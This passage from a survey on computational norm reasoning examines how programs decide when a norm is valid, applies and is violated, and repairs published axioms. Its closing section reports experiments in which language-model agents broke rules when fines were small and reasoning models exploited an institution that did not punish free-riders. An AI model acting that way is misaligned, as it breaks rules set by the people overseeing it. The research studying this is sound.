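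The tests can also disagree the other way round. In Akinkunmi and Babalola's tax rule, a taxpayer must pay within the first 31 days of the year, and the situation is the whole year. Suppose someone misses the January deadline and parliament repeals the rule in June. In March the program reports a violation. When the repeal is added to its data, the program withdraws the report, because June falls within the situation and so the rule is not valid for that year. An ordinary repeal has then removed a past violation, as an annulment would. This would not have happened if the drafter had described the situation as 1 January.

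Enactment causes a similar problem. If the city enacts the snow rule at 12, when it is already snowing, the robot has no duty under the axiom because the rule was not yet law at 10. But the duty depends on the end of the snow, and the rule was law by then.

The axiom goes wrong in these cases because it requires the norm to be valid throughout the situation, while the norm's effect depends on one point in it. A small repair is to test validity at a single time:

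```
validAt(N, T)  ←  enactAt(N, T0), T0 ≤ T,
                  not repealed(N, T0, T)
```

For an obligation, T should be the time when the duty arises, such as the end of the snow or 1 January. For a prohibition, it should be the time of the forbidden act. The drafter has to record when each duty arises, because the time constraint may not include it. The tax rule's constraint, for instance, sets only a latest time.

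The next table compares the tests for agents who never do what the rule requires:

| Case | Valid throughout the situation (the axiom) | Valid at the time of the violation (the introduction) | Valid when the duty arises (the repair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City repeals the snow rule at 15 | No violation | No violation | No violation |
| City repeals the snow rule at 22 | Violation | No violation | Violation |
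| City enacts the snow rule at 12 | No violation | Violation | Violation |
| Parliament repeals the tax rule in June | No violation | Violation | Violation |

Under the repaired axiom, the robot still has its duty after a repeal at 22. The city's law on repeal determines whether it should. If the city repealed the rule because sweeping damages the paving, the robot should not start at 23. But a seller who has already taken a customer's money should probably not be excused from delivering because the marketplace changes its rules a day later. To let a repeal end pending duties, the axiom can also require the norm to be valid at the deadline.

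Neither version can represent a retroactive annulment properly, because each repeal has only one date. An annulment needs two, as in a bitemporal database.

### When a program can report a violation

Suppose the snow stops at 20 and someone queries the program at 21. The robot has not started sweeping, and it still has three time units left. No condition in the violation axiom mentions the current time or requires the deadline to have passed. If "not" is negation as failure, the program finds no record of sweeping, treats this as proof that the robot did not sweep, and reports a violation. When the robot starts at 23, the program withdraws the report, but by then the city may have sent a fine.

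Akinkunmi and Babalola say only that the negation in this part of their paper is non-classical. Classical negation would cause the opposite problem, because the program could report a violation only if it could prove that the robot never swept in the permitted period. A log of the robot's actions does not prove this, so a robot that ignored every snowfall would never be fined.

Fornara and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They describe events in OWL, a language for data on the web in which a missing fact may still be true, so a driver with no recorded payment may still have paid. They solve this by treating the deadline as an event. When a car enters the area, the program creates a record of the duty, links it to the name of the norm and calculates the deadline. If a suitable payment comes before the deadline, the program marks the duty as fulfilled. Otherwise, a rule outside OWL marks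 it as violated when the deadline arrives. In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, too, an omission counts as a violation only at a deadline.

The smallest repair to the 2018 axiom adds the deadline and the current time, and requires that the deadline has passed. For the snowfall, the deadline is 24, so the program cannot report a violation until 25. If a constraint sets no latest time, no violation ever follows, which is correct for an obligation without a deadline.

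The clock does not help if records arrive late. If the robot started at 23 but its log reaches the city at 30, the program will still report a violation at 25. The city therefore has to either wait until the record is complete up to the deadline or treat the first report as provisional.

The axiom for conforming to a prohibition needs a similar repair, but the axiom for violating one does not. Akinkunmi and Babalola give the example of a rule that students may not enter an examination more than 30 minutes after it starts. Ten minutes into the examination, nobody has broken the rule, so the program reports that every absent student has conformed to it, even though one of them may still enter too late.

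### Smaller defects

Some other defects are probably just slips in writing, but a programmer who copied the axioms exactly would run into them:

| Defect | What goes wrong | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|
| The axioms for conforming to a permission do not check validity | After the university repeals the permission to wear identity cards on duty, staff still count as conforming to it | Add the validity condition |
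| In the axiom for violating an obligation, the token mentions `act-type`, but the search for actions uses `a-type` | If `a-type` is a new variable, a robot that spreads salt at 22 escapes a violation | Use `act-type` in both places |
| In the axiom for violating a prohibition, the ban applies to agent p, but agent a performs the action | The program can blame an invigilator for breaking a ban on late candidates | Use a in both places |
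| The same axiom asks for the time of the agent, `timeA(a)`, and not the time of the action | The time constraint has no action to check | Write `timeA(act)` |
| The citizenship example uses `Enact`, but the validity axiom uses `Enact-at` | The program never finds the enactment, so the norm is never valid | Use one name |

The missing validity check for permissions does little harm as long as nothing depends on conforming to a permission. It would matter if a drafter used permissions as exceptions. Suppose a city permits doctors on call to park in the rain and the program excuses anyone who conforms to that permission. After the city repeals the permission, the program would still excuse the doctors.

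Another defect is that the conclusion of the axioms includes the agent, the norm and the situation but not the action. Suppose a single acknowledgement of payment covers two orders. The 48-hour rule then produces one token for each order, and both tokens have the same seller, situation and identifier. If the seller supplies only one order, the program derives that the seller both conformed to the rule and violated it in the same situation. Each conclusion is true of one order, but the program cannot show the customer which order is missing. Adding the action to the conclusion solves this.

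With all these repairs, the axiom for violating an obligation becomes:

```
violate(A, N, S, X)  ←  normPos(A, obl(X), S, C, N),
                        arises(N, S, U), validAt(N, U),
                        deadline(C, S, D), now(T), D < T,
                        not done(A, X, S, C)
```

U is the time when the duty arises, D is the deadline and T is the current time. Suppose the city repeals the snow rule at time 22 and the robot never sweeps. The rule was valid when the duty arose, but at time 21 the deadline of 24 has not passed, so there is no violation yet. At time 25, every condition holds, and the program reports that the robot violated Norm001 by not sweeping after this snowfall.

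### A norm in six parts

Akinkunmi and Babalola consider their formalism closest to one that Panagiotidi, Nieves and Vázquez-Salceda published in 2009, in *A framework to model norm dynamics in Answer Set Programming*. On their account, a norm in that formalism has six parts. The snow rule might look like this:

| Part | Snow rule |
|---|---|
| Actor | The robot |
| Modality (obligation or permission) | Obligation |
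| Activating condition | The snow has stopped |
| Maintenance condition | No more than 4 time units have passed since the snow stopped |
| Deontic statement (the change that the actor must bring about) | The robot has started sweeping |
| Deactivating condition | The robot has started sweeping |

The norm becomes active when the activating condition becomes true, and it stays active until the deactivating condition becomes true. If the maintenance condition becomes false while the norm is active, the actor has violated the norm. A robot that starts at 23 deactivates the norm in time. If it has not started when the 4 units run out, it is in violation. At 21 the maintenance condition is still true, so this method does not flag a violation too early.

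The six parts cover applicability and effect but leave validity implicit. A norm can be valid without being active, as a snow rule is all summer. A drafter could add "the rule is in the rule book" to the activating condition of every norm. A repeal at 15 would then prevent the duty from arising, while a repeal at 22 would leave it in place. The drafter could also add the repeal to the deactivating condition, so that a repeal at 22 would free the robot. But that condition is supposed to show that the actor has done what the norm required, so the record would no longer show whether the robot had swept or the city had released it.

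Akinkunmi and Babalola object that the 2009 formalism has no names for particular occurrences of a condition. This matters when duties overlap. Suppose it snows from 10 to 20 and again from 21 to 22, and the robot starts sweeping at 25. It is too late for the first snowfall, which had a deadline of 24, but in time for the second, which has a deadline of 26. In the 2018 formalism, the snowfalls are different situations, so the program can derive a violation for the first and conformance for the second. If a norm can only be active or inactive, it is already active when the second snowfall ends, and its six parts have no place for a second deadline.

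### Violations with a time

In *Temporal reasoning*, Stratulat, Clerin-Debart and Enjalbert (2001) translate constraints on what agents must do into constraints on time. They describe using this approach to detect violations and schedule actions. According to Akinkunmi and Babalola, Stratulat et al. define an agent obliged to act between t1 and t2 as in violation at time t if t is later than t2 and the agent has still not acted.

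The robot is obliged to start sweeping between 20 and 24. The violation holds at 25 if the robot has not started by then, but it does not hold at 21. This definition therefore contains the condition missing from the 2018 axiom.

But it leaves applicability implicit. The interval from 20 to 24 is already part of the obligation, so something else must have observed the snow and calculated the interval. Validity is only partly explicit. In the notation that Akinkunmi and Babalola attribute to Stratulat and colleagues, an obligation holds during a second interval, and the city's repeal could end that interval at 22. But the definition of violation, as they report it, does not specify whether the obligation must still hold at the deadline. There is also no general rule for the repeal to refer to, so someone would have to end each robot's obligation separately.

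| Approach | Applicability | Effect | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akinkunmi and Babalola | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit, but over the whole situation |
| Six-part norm (2009) | Explicit | Explicit | Implicit |
| Stratulat and colleagues | Implicit | Explicit | Partly explicit, for the obligation and not for a general rule |
| Fornara and colleagues | Explicit | Explicit | Partly explicit, since the trigger must come after the norm's creation but no condition covers repeal |

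Akinkunmi and Babalola reject timed violations because they think a violation occurs under particular circumstances rather than at a particular time. They find it more meaningful to report that Mr X broke the promptness rule for a certain class on 1 April 2016 than that he failed to be in the lecture theatre between 10:00 and 10:10 that day. The first report is more useful to Mr X because he can see what the duty was for. This supports adding the circumstances to the report, but it doesn't justify leaving out the time.

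A program needs the time of a violation to avoid accusing an agent too early and to apply the validity test in Akinkunmi and Babalola's introduction. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* represents each violation by a norm, an agent, the time from which the conduct counted and the time at which the violation occurred. A tenant who misses the rent in May and June has therefore violated the same norm twice, and the landlord can record that the tenant has made up for one violation but not the other.

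## How multi-agent systems handle the three problems

A sweeping robot's duties depend on the weather and the city's rules, but an agent's duties in a marketplace also depend on what other agents have done. For example, a bid may count only if someone has invited it, and a seller may owe nothing until a buyer has paid. Researchers have developed detailed ways to compute when such duties arise and what they require, but their systems mostly take the set of existing norms as given.

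### An explorer that failed to report

Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, formalise a contract-net protocol, a procedure for putting a task out to tender. A cartographer invites explorers to bid for a survey of oil deposits, awards the task to one of them, receives the result and pays. The specification has four levels:

- physical capability, or what an agent can do in practice;
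- institutional power;
- permissions, prohibitions and obligations;
- sanctions for breaking the rules.

Artikis and Sergot separate power, permission and physical capability with an example from David Makinson. A priest can have the power to marry a couple even though his church forbids it, so the marriage counts even if the church punishes him. If he is too ill to perform the ceremony, he still has the power but not the physical capability.

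In the contract net, any agent can send any message at any time, but a message takes effect only if the sender has the power to send it. An agent may do exactly what it has the power to do, a simplification that Artikis and colleagues chose for this example. Their published run has a cartographer, c1, and three explorers:

| Time | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c1 invites bids | The explorers have the power to bid from time 2 |
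| 2 | e2 bids | e2 loses the power to bid |
| 3 | Bidding closes | e1 and e3 lose the power to bid |
| 4 | e1 bids | None, because e1 no longer has the power |
| 5 | c1 changes the task and invites new bids | The explorers have the power to bid from time 6 |
| 6 | e2 bids | e2 loses the power to bid |
| 7 | Bidding closes | c1 has the power to award e2 the task from time 8 |
| 8 | c1 awards the task to e2 | c1 has no powers left |
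| 9 | Reporting opens | e2 has the power and the duty to report from time 10 |
| 10 | Reporting closes, and e2 has not reported | The duty ends, and e2 is under a sanction from time 11 |

In simplified notation, these event-calculus rules produce e2's power to bid, its duty and its sanction:

```
initiates(invite(C, E, Task), pow(E, bid(Task2)), T)  ←
              holdsAt(pow(C, invite(C, E, Task)), T),
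              matches(Task, Task2)

initiates(reportingOpens, obl(E, report), T)  ←
              holdsAt(validAward(E), T)

terminates(reportingCloses, obl(E, report), T)

initiates(reportingCloses, sanctioned(E), T)  ←
              holdsAt(obl(E, report), T)
```

Under the first rule, the invitation at time 5 gives e2 the power to bid for any task that matches the one on offer. Its bid at time 6 therefore counts, and similar rules let c1 award the task once bidding has closed. The duty to report starts after the task is awarded at time 8 and reporting opens at time 9. A fluent still holds at the moment an event ends it, so e2 still has the duty when reporting closes at time 10. This satisfies the last rule's condition, so the sanction follows.

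If the clock has only whole numbers, e2 could not have avoided this sanction. At time 9 it did not yet have the power to report. A report at time 10 would have ended the duty only from time 11, so the duty would still have been in place when the last rule was applied. Closing the reporting period at time 12 would solve the problem, because a report at time 10 or 11 would then end the duty in time.

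Breaking the rules has mild consequences in this example. The sanction is just a record that e2 failed to comply, and e2's duty to report ends at the deadline. e1 also did something forbidden by bidding at time 4 without the power to do so, but it faces no sanction because the specification has sanctions only for unmet obligations.

### Rules fixed before the agents start

The contract net covers applicability and effect in detail, but norm validity does not arise because Artikis and colleagues assume that the rules stay the same while the agents run. They use the word "valid", which they admit is not ideal, for actions that the agent had the institutional power to perform at the time. For example, e2's bid at time 6 is valid and e1's bid at time 4 is not.

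Artikis named norm validity as one of the three problems in his 2003 thesis, so the omission is presumably deliberate. Artikis and Sergot give several reasons to fix the rules at design time. Designers usually have more resources than agents do at run time, and they can change the environment as well as the rules, for instance by adding traffic lights where robots cross. Agents that know the rules beforehand can plan to avoid conflicts or decide not to join. These are good reasons to write rules early, but a marketplace that runs for years will still need to amend its rules. Artikis and Sergot say they are working on specifications that can change at run time.

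Fixed rules also let designers check a system before anyone uses it. Artikis and colleagues wrote a second version of the contract net in C+, a language that describes every possible state and every step between states. A program called the Causal Calculator can search the possible sequences of steps, or runs. With three explorers and at most two rounds of bidding, the longest run has 22 steps. The program searched up to that length and found no state in which an agent had to report on a task it had not won, so the protocol has no such state under these limits.

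The Causal Calculator was too slow to use while the agents were running. It has to translate the whole specification into propositional logic before it can answer a query, and it must repeat part of this work whenever an agent joins or leaves or someone introduces a new task. It also computes a complete description of every state, even if the query concerns only one agent's current powers. The event-calculus version was fast enough and scaled better with additional agents and rounds, but its program only works forwards from a record of events.

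Another option, called regimentation, is to make violations impossible. Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, report that agents can never violate the norms in ISLANDER, an early tool for specifying electronic institutions. Regimentation works only for some rules. For example, a marketplace can enforce a ban on late bids by blocking them, but has no way to force an explorer to survey an oil field.

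Alechina and colleagues also differ from Akinkunmi and Babalola in calling a norm high-level if it concerns a state that agents should bring about, and low-level if it concerns the agents' actions. By that definition, the duty to start sweeping after snow is low-level, but Akinkunmi and Babalola call it high-level because the norm describes what triggers the duty.

### The life of a single duty

A marketplace with one delivery rule may have thousands of deliveries pending. Chopra and Singh (2016), in *Custard*, call the general rule a norm schema and each case of it a norm instance. Custard is a language for writing schemas, and its compiler turns each schema into database queries that find the instances at every stage of their lives. The 48-hour rule might look like this:

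```
commitment  Delivery  seller to customer
create      Ordered
detach      PayAck
discharge   Supplied [PayAck, PayAck + 48]
```

Each customer's order creates an instance. The acknowledgement of payment detaches it, so the seller's duty becomes unconditional. Supplying the order within the interval discharges the duty, and failing to do so violates it. If the rule also set a time limit for the acknowledgement and none arrived, the instance would expire. Intervals in Custard exclude their endpoint, so a seller who supplies the order exactly 48 hours later is too late.

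For a prohibition, the last two outcomes are reversed, because performing the action is a violation and not performing it is compliance. Chopra and Singh treat powers and authorisations as impossible to violate. They assume that the computer system gives authorised agents access, and that an agent exercises a power by making the right declaration.

Each type of event has a key in the database, such as an order number, so Custard can match each delivery to its own order.

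Custard also avoids reporting a violation too early, unlike Akinkunmi and Babalola's axioms, which were published two years later. Suppose the acknowledgement arrives at hour 10 and someone queries the database at hour 30, when the seller has not yet supplied the order. Custard reports no violation, because it dates a failure to act to the end of the interval, here hour 58, and returns only events dated before the present.

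Chopra and Singh prove that their results are stable, so a violated instance stays violated. The proof assumes the database is complete up to the time of the query, so a record that arrives late can still overturn a result. Stability is also unsuitable for annulment, which is supposed to remove past violations.

Because of how Custard dates omissions, a commitment in one of Chopra and Singh's own examples can never be violated. A company that stores health data commits to each patient that, if the patient allows a third party to see the data and does not revoke this permission, it will authorise that party within a day. The schema contains the clause "Allowed except Revoked" and sets no time limit for revoking. In Custard, a patient counts as not having revoked permission only once the time for revoking is over, and here it never is. The commitment is therefore never detached, so the company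 does not violate it even by ignoring its patients. Counting only revocations within the first day would solve this.

### Which kinds of norm a model can express

T-Norm, the model behind Fornara and colleagues' rule for drivers in Milan, also creates a separate record for each duty. Roshankish and Fornara, in *A Methodology for Formalizing Different Types of Norms*, explain how to translate a norm from ordinary language into this model. A T-Norm rule has the following outline:

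```
ON     a triggering event
THEN   create a duty
       ON    a regulated action BEFORE a limiting event
       THEN  fulfilled (or violated)
       ELSE  violated (or fulfilled)
```

The same outline works for obligations and prohibitions. Acting before the limit fulfils an obligation but violates a prohibition. One of Roshankish and Fornara's examples is an Italian rule that libraries may not lend a DVD until two years after its release. The release is the trigger, lending is the regulated action, and the end of the two years is the limit.

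Papers that present a model of norms often do not specify which norms it can express. Roshankish and Fornara therefore propose five distinctions for comparing models, and each of them bears mainly on one of the three problems:

| Distinction | Problem |
|---|---|
| Does the norm have a triggering condition? | Applicability |
| Is the condition an event or a state? | Applicability |
| Does the norm create an obligation or a prohibition? | Effect |
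| Does the regulated action have a time limit? | Effect |
| Does the duty fall on one known agent or on anyone in a group? | Effect |

T-Norm accepts only events as triggers, because an event cannot be undone, whereas a state can end. OWL-POLAR, an older model, accepts states, as in a duty to leave a building while there is a risk of fire. But it activates a norm only for a particular agent, so it cannot express the DVD rule, which binds every library in Italy at once.

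None of the five distinctions concerns validity. Two models could match on all five even if only one of them could represent the repeal of a norm.

Some choices in formalising a norm affect how much computation it needs as well as what it means. Roshankish and Fornara consider a school where pupils must return to their classrooms within five minutes of the bell. A program that checks this obligation has to record a fulfilment or violation for every pupil. They suggest instead prohibiting pupils from being in the courtyard more than five minutes after the bell, which takes less computation because the program records only violations. However, a pupil who hides in the library violates the obligation but not the prohibition.

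### How a planning agent finds the norms that matter

In the approaches described so far, a program observes agents from outside. But an agent choosing what to do has to find out which norms affect its plan before it acts. *Nu-BDI* (Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues) adds this ability to a standard design for software agents, in which an agent has beliefs, goals and a library of plans.

In their system, a norm consists of an obligation or prohibition, an activation condition, an expiration condition and a name. The agent compares the two conditions with its own beliefs. When the activation condition is true of a particular place, say, the agent creates a specific norm for that place. In their example, an agent is handling an emergency in area 2, which it believes is unsafe. It also believes that areas 3 and 6 are unsafe. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area, and another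 requires it to reroute traffic from an unsafe area through one of the next three. The agent goes through its plan and attaches limits to each step:

| Step | Limit |
|---|---|
| Isolate area 2 | None |
| Evacuate people from area 2 to area Y | Y is not 3 or 6 |
| Reroute traffic through area Z | Z is from 3 to 5 |

Moving people to area 4 and traffic through area 5 satisfies all the limits. If no plan satisfies them, the agent can still choose one. It takes each plan's value, adds the benefit of complying with norms, subtracts the penalty for violating them and chooses the plan with the highest total. It might therefore evacuate people to area 3 if leaving them where they are would be worse.

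The definition and the algorithm in *Nu-BDI* differ on how long an activation condition must hold. Under the definition, a specific norm is in effect only while its activation condition is true and its expiration condition is false. The algorithm creates the norm when the activation condition becomes true but removes it only when the expiration condition becomes true. In another of Meneguzzi and colleagues' examples, the agent must fly a helicopter over any high-risk area, and the norm expires if the weather is poor. Suppose area 10 stops being high-risk while the weather is good. The duty then ends under the definition, but the algorithm keeps it.

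This is the applicability problem again. The algorithm is right for the seller, whose duty should outlast the arrival of the acknowledgement, but the definition seems right for the helicopter. Adding "or the area is no longer high-risk" to the expiration condition would make the algorithm give the same result as the definition for the helicopter, but the language allows only "and" and "not", so the drafter would need to define a new term that covers both cases.

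The agent's algorithm for turning prohibitions into limits also contains a mistake. Suppose a norm forbids evacuating people to areas numbered 3 to 6. The correct limit is that the area number, Y, is less than 3 or greater than 6. The algorithm reverses each part of the condition separately and requires both results, so Y must be less than 3 and greater than 6. Every evacuation plan then appears to break the norm. The paper's example avoids this problem because its prohibition has only one condition on Y.

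### Changing norms while agents are running

Some systems create duties at run time without changing any general norm. In *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan consider an organisation that coordinates its agents by creating obligations and prohibitions for individual agents as events unfold, and sanctions those that fail to comply. *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, connects such agents to an organisation through a shared store, which contains the state of the environment and the current duties and sanctions.

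Changing the general norms is a different matter. Tinnemeier and co-authors proposed a rule-based mechanism for it in 2010. Any such mechanism has to settle what happens to duties that the old norm has already created. Suppose an acknowledgement arrives at hour 10 and the marketplace deletes the 48-hour rule at hour 22. If nobody has planned for this, the result depends on how the system stores duties:

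| System | What would happen to the duty from hour 10 |
|---|---|
| Custard | It disappears, and so do all earlier violations of the rule |
| T-Norm | It stays on record, but nothing marks it as fulfilled or violated |
| Nu-BDI | It stays in effect until its expiration condition is true |

Custard stores only events and computes duties from the schema when queried, so deleting the schema works much like an annulment. T-Norm stores the duty when the trigger occurs, but the second half of the same rule determines whether the agent has fulfilled it. To keep pending duties in force, the marketplace would have to delete only the first half. Nu-BDI copies the conditions of the general norm into each specific norm, so deleting the general norm works like an abrogation.

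Which of these outcomes occurs should depend on the law on repeal, not on the design of the database. One solution is to give the general norm a start and end date and to store its name with each duty, as T-Norm and Nu-BDI do. The marketplace could then end the norm and either keep or cancel the duties that carry its name.

### "Why was I sanctioned?"

An agent that receives a sanction may not know which rule it broke, or whether it broke one. Artikis and colleagues thought that explaining why an action was or was not valid would be invaluable to agents and their designers, but their programs did not do this. Lloyd and Lewis (2026), in *Constraint-driven abductive explanations as a mechanism for reflective normative reasoning*, propose a way to explain sanctions. They argue that the agent needs to find out which expectations were in force, whether the norm's conditions were present and how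 others recognise a violation.

The event calculus works out the consequences of known events. Lloyd and Lewis use the abductive event calculus, which starts from an outcome and looks for events that could have led to it. Earlier versions could explain why a fact holds, and they extend the method to explain why an event, such as a sanction, happened. Before the program adds an event to an explanation, it looks for earlier events and facts that satisfy the event's preconditions.

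Lloyd and Lewis give the example of residents who put their rubbish bins out on the street and should bring them in after collection. Following the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, they represent this norm by two expectations, that most people bring their bins in and that people think one ought to. Imposing a sanction is also a norm, with its own pair of expectations. It takes two preconditions from the main norm, that the collectors have emptied the bins and that people think one ought to bring them in.

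When the agent asks why it received a sanction, the program returns two explanations:

1. The resident put the bin out and the collectors emptied it, and the sanction came afterwards.
2. The sanction happened, and nothing in the record justifies it.

The second explanation is useful because real sanctions can be mistakes or acts of revenge. It can also prompt the agent to look for a rule it does not know about.

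The first explanation leaves out the most important fact, that the resident did not bring the bin in. None of the preconditions Lloyd and Lewis list for the sanction requires this. Unless another axiom makes bringing the bin in cancel one of them, the program would give the same explanation to a resident who had complied. It would help to add "the bin is still out" as a precondition, together with a deadline that gives the resident time to fetch the bin after the collection.

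Lloyd and Lewis's questions are close to the three problems. Whether the norm's conditions were present is a question of applicability, and recognising a violation requires knowing the norm's effect. Which expectations were in force resembles a question of validity, but a social norm has no enactment to look up and lasts as long as enough people have the expectations. In the example, the expectations exist from the start and never change, so the program cannot yet explain a sanction from a neighbour who still follows a custom that everyone else has dropped.

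Lloyd and Lewis acknowledge several other limits. The example has only one agent, which has complete information. The program cannot choose between explanations, and it cannot revise its own rules when it finds no explanation.

### Language-model agents

The planning agents above receive their norms as formulas, whereas an agent based on a language model usually gets them in ordinary language or has to infer them from what others do. Recent experiments have tested whether such agents know the norm, notice that it covers their situation and then follow it.

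*NormGym* (2026) places an agent among others that already follow a norm, and the agent has to infer the norm while completing a task. Inferring the norm seems to be harder than the task itself. Claude Opus 5 completed its task 95.7% of the time. When the experimenters told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its rate of completing the task while following the norm rose to 90.7%.

An agent could also succeed by copying its neighbours without identifying which of their habits is a norm. To test for this, the experimenters took the eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an extra, unrelated habit that nobody was punished for lacking. The model kept its perfect score on six norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It therefore seems to do more than imitate, although the irrelevant habit interfered in two cases.

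*NormAct* (2026) tests whether planners notice that a norm applies to a situation. A planner sees a scene and gets an ordinary goal that mentions no norm. The experimenters repeat the test with a broad reminder, such as "traffic rules", and then with the specific rule, keeping everything else the same. If a planner complies only after reading the specific rule, it could follow the rule but failed to connect it with the scene.

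Even an agent that has been told the rule may break it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) varied the size of the fine and what the agent learned about a peer, with a nominal 25 runs for each combination. With a small fine, the compliance rates were:

| What the agent learned | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a peer | 96% | 84% |
| A peer escaped the fine | 91% | 52% |
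| A peer paid the fine | 100% | 100% |
| A peer complied | 100% | 100% |

With a medium or large fine, both models always complied. Qwen also always complied with no fine, so it broke the rule only when there was a small fine. Perhaps it treated the small fine as a price worth paying, especially when it might not have to pay. The drop from 100% to 84% is only four runs and could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop to 52%.

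The agents' compliance also depended on the source of the norm. They complied most with norms from the community, followed by norms from the media and then industry, and complied with all three more than with the default government regulation. How readily these agents comply therefore does not reliably show which norms are law.

Other experiments let agents punish each other. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes one by Vallinder and Hughes, in which twelve copies of a model decide over twelve rounds how much to give one another. When the agents could spend resources to punish others, Claude models did so sparingly and ended up somewhat better off, while Gemini models punished too much and lost resources. The paper argues that the results of such games depend largely on the payoffs the experimenters choose. The results show that language models can sustain a norm, but not what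 the models would treat as important without those payoffs.

*PAVE* (2026) reviews experiments on enforcement, including one in which agents chose between an institution that punished free-riders and one that did not. GPT-4o agents joined the punishing institution and cooperated, while models trained to reason step by step systematically chose the one without punishment and exploited it. According to *PAVE*, none of the studies it reviews examines whether compliance recovers after enforcement stops partway through.

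Repealing a rule during the run would directly test whether an agent understands norm validity. Stopping enforcement would not, because a rule that nobody enforces can remain valid. Suppose the agent is a seller with one payment acknowledged at hour 10 and another at hour 30, and the marketplace repeals the 48-hour rule at hour 22 but keeps duties that have already arisen. The seller must still deliver the first order by hour 58, but the second has no deadline under that rule. An agent that ignores the repeal will apply the deadline to both orders, and one that checks only the current rules will apply it to neither.
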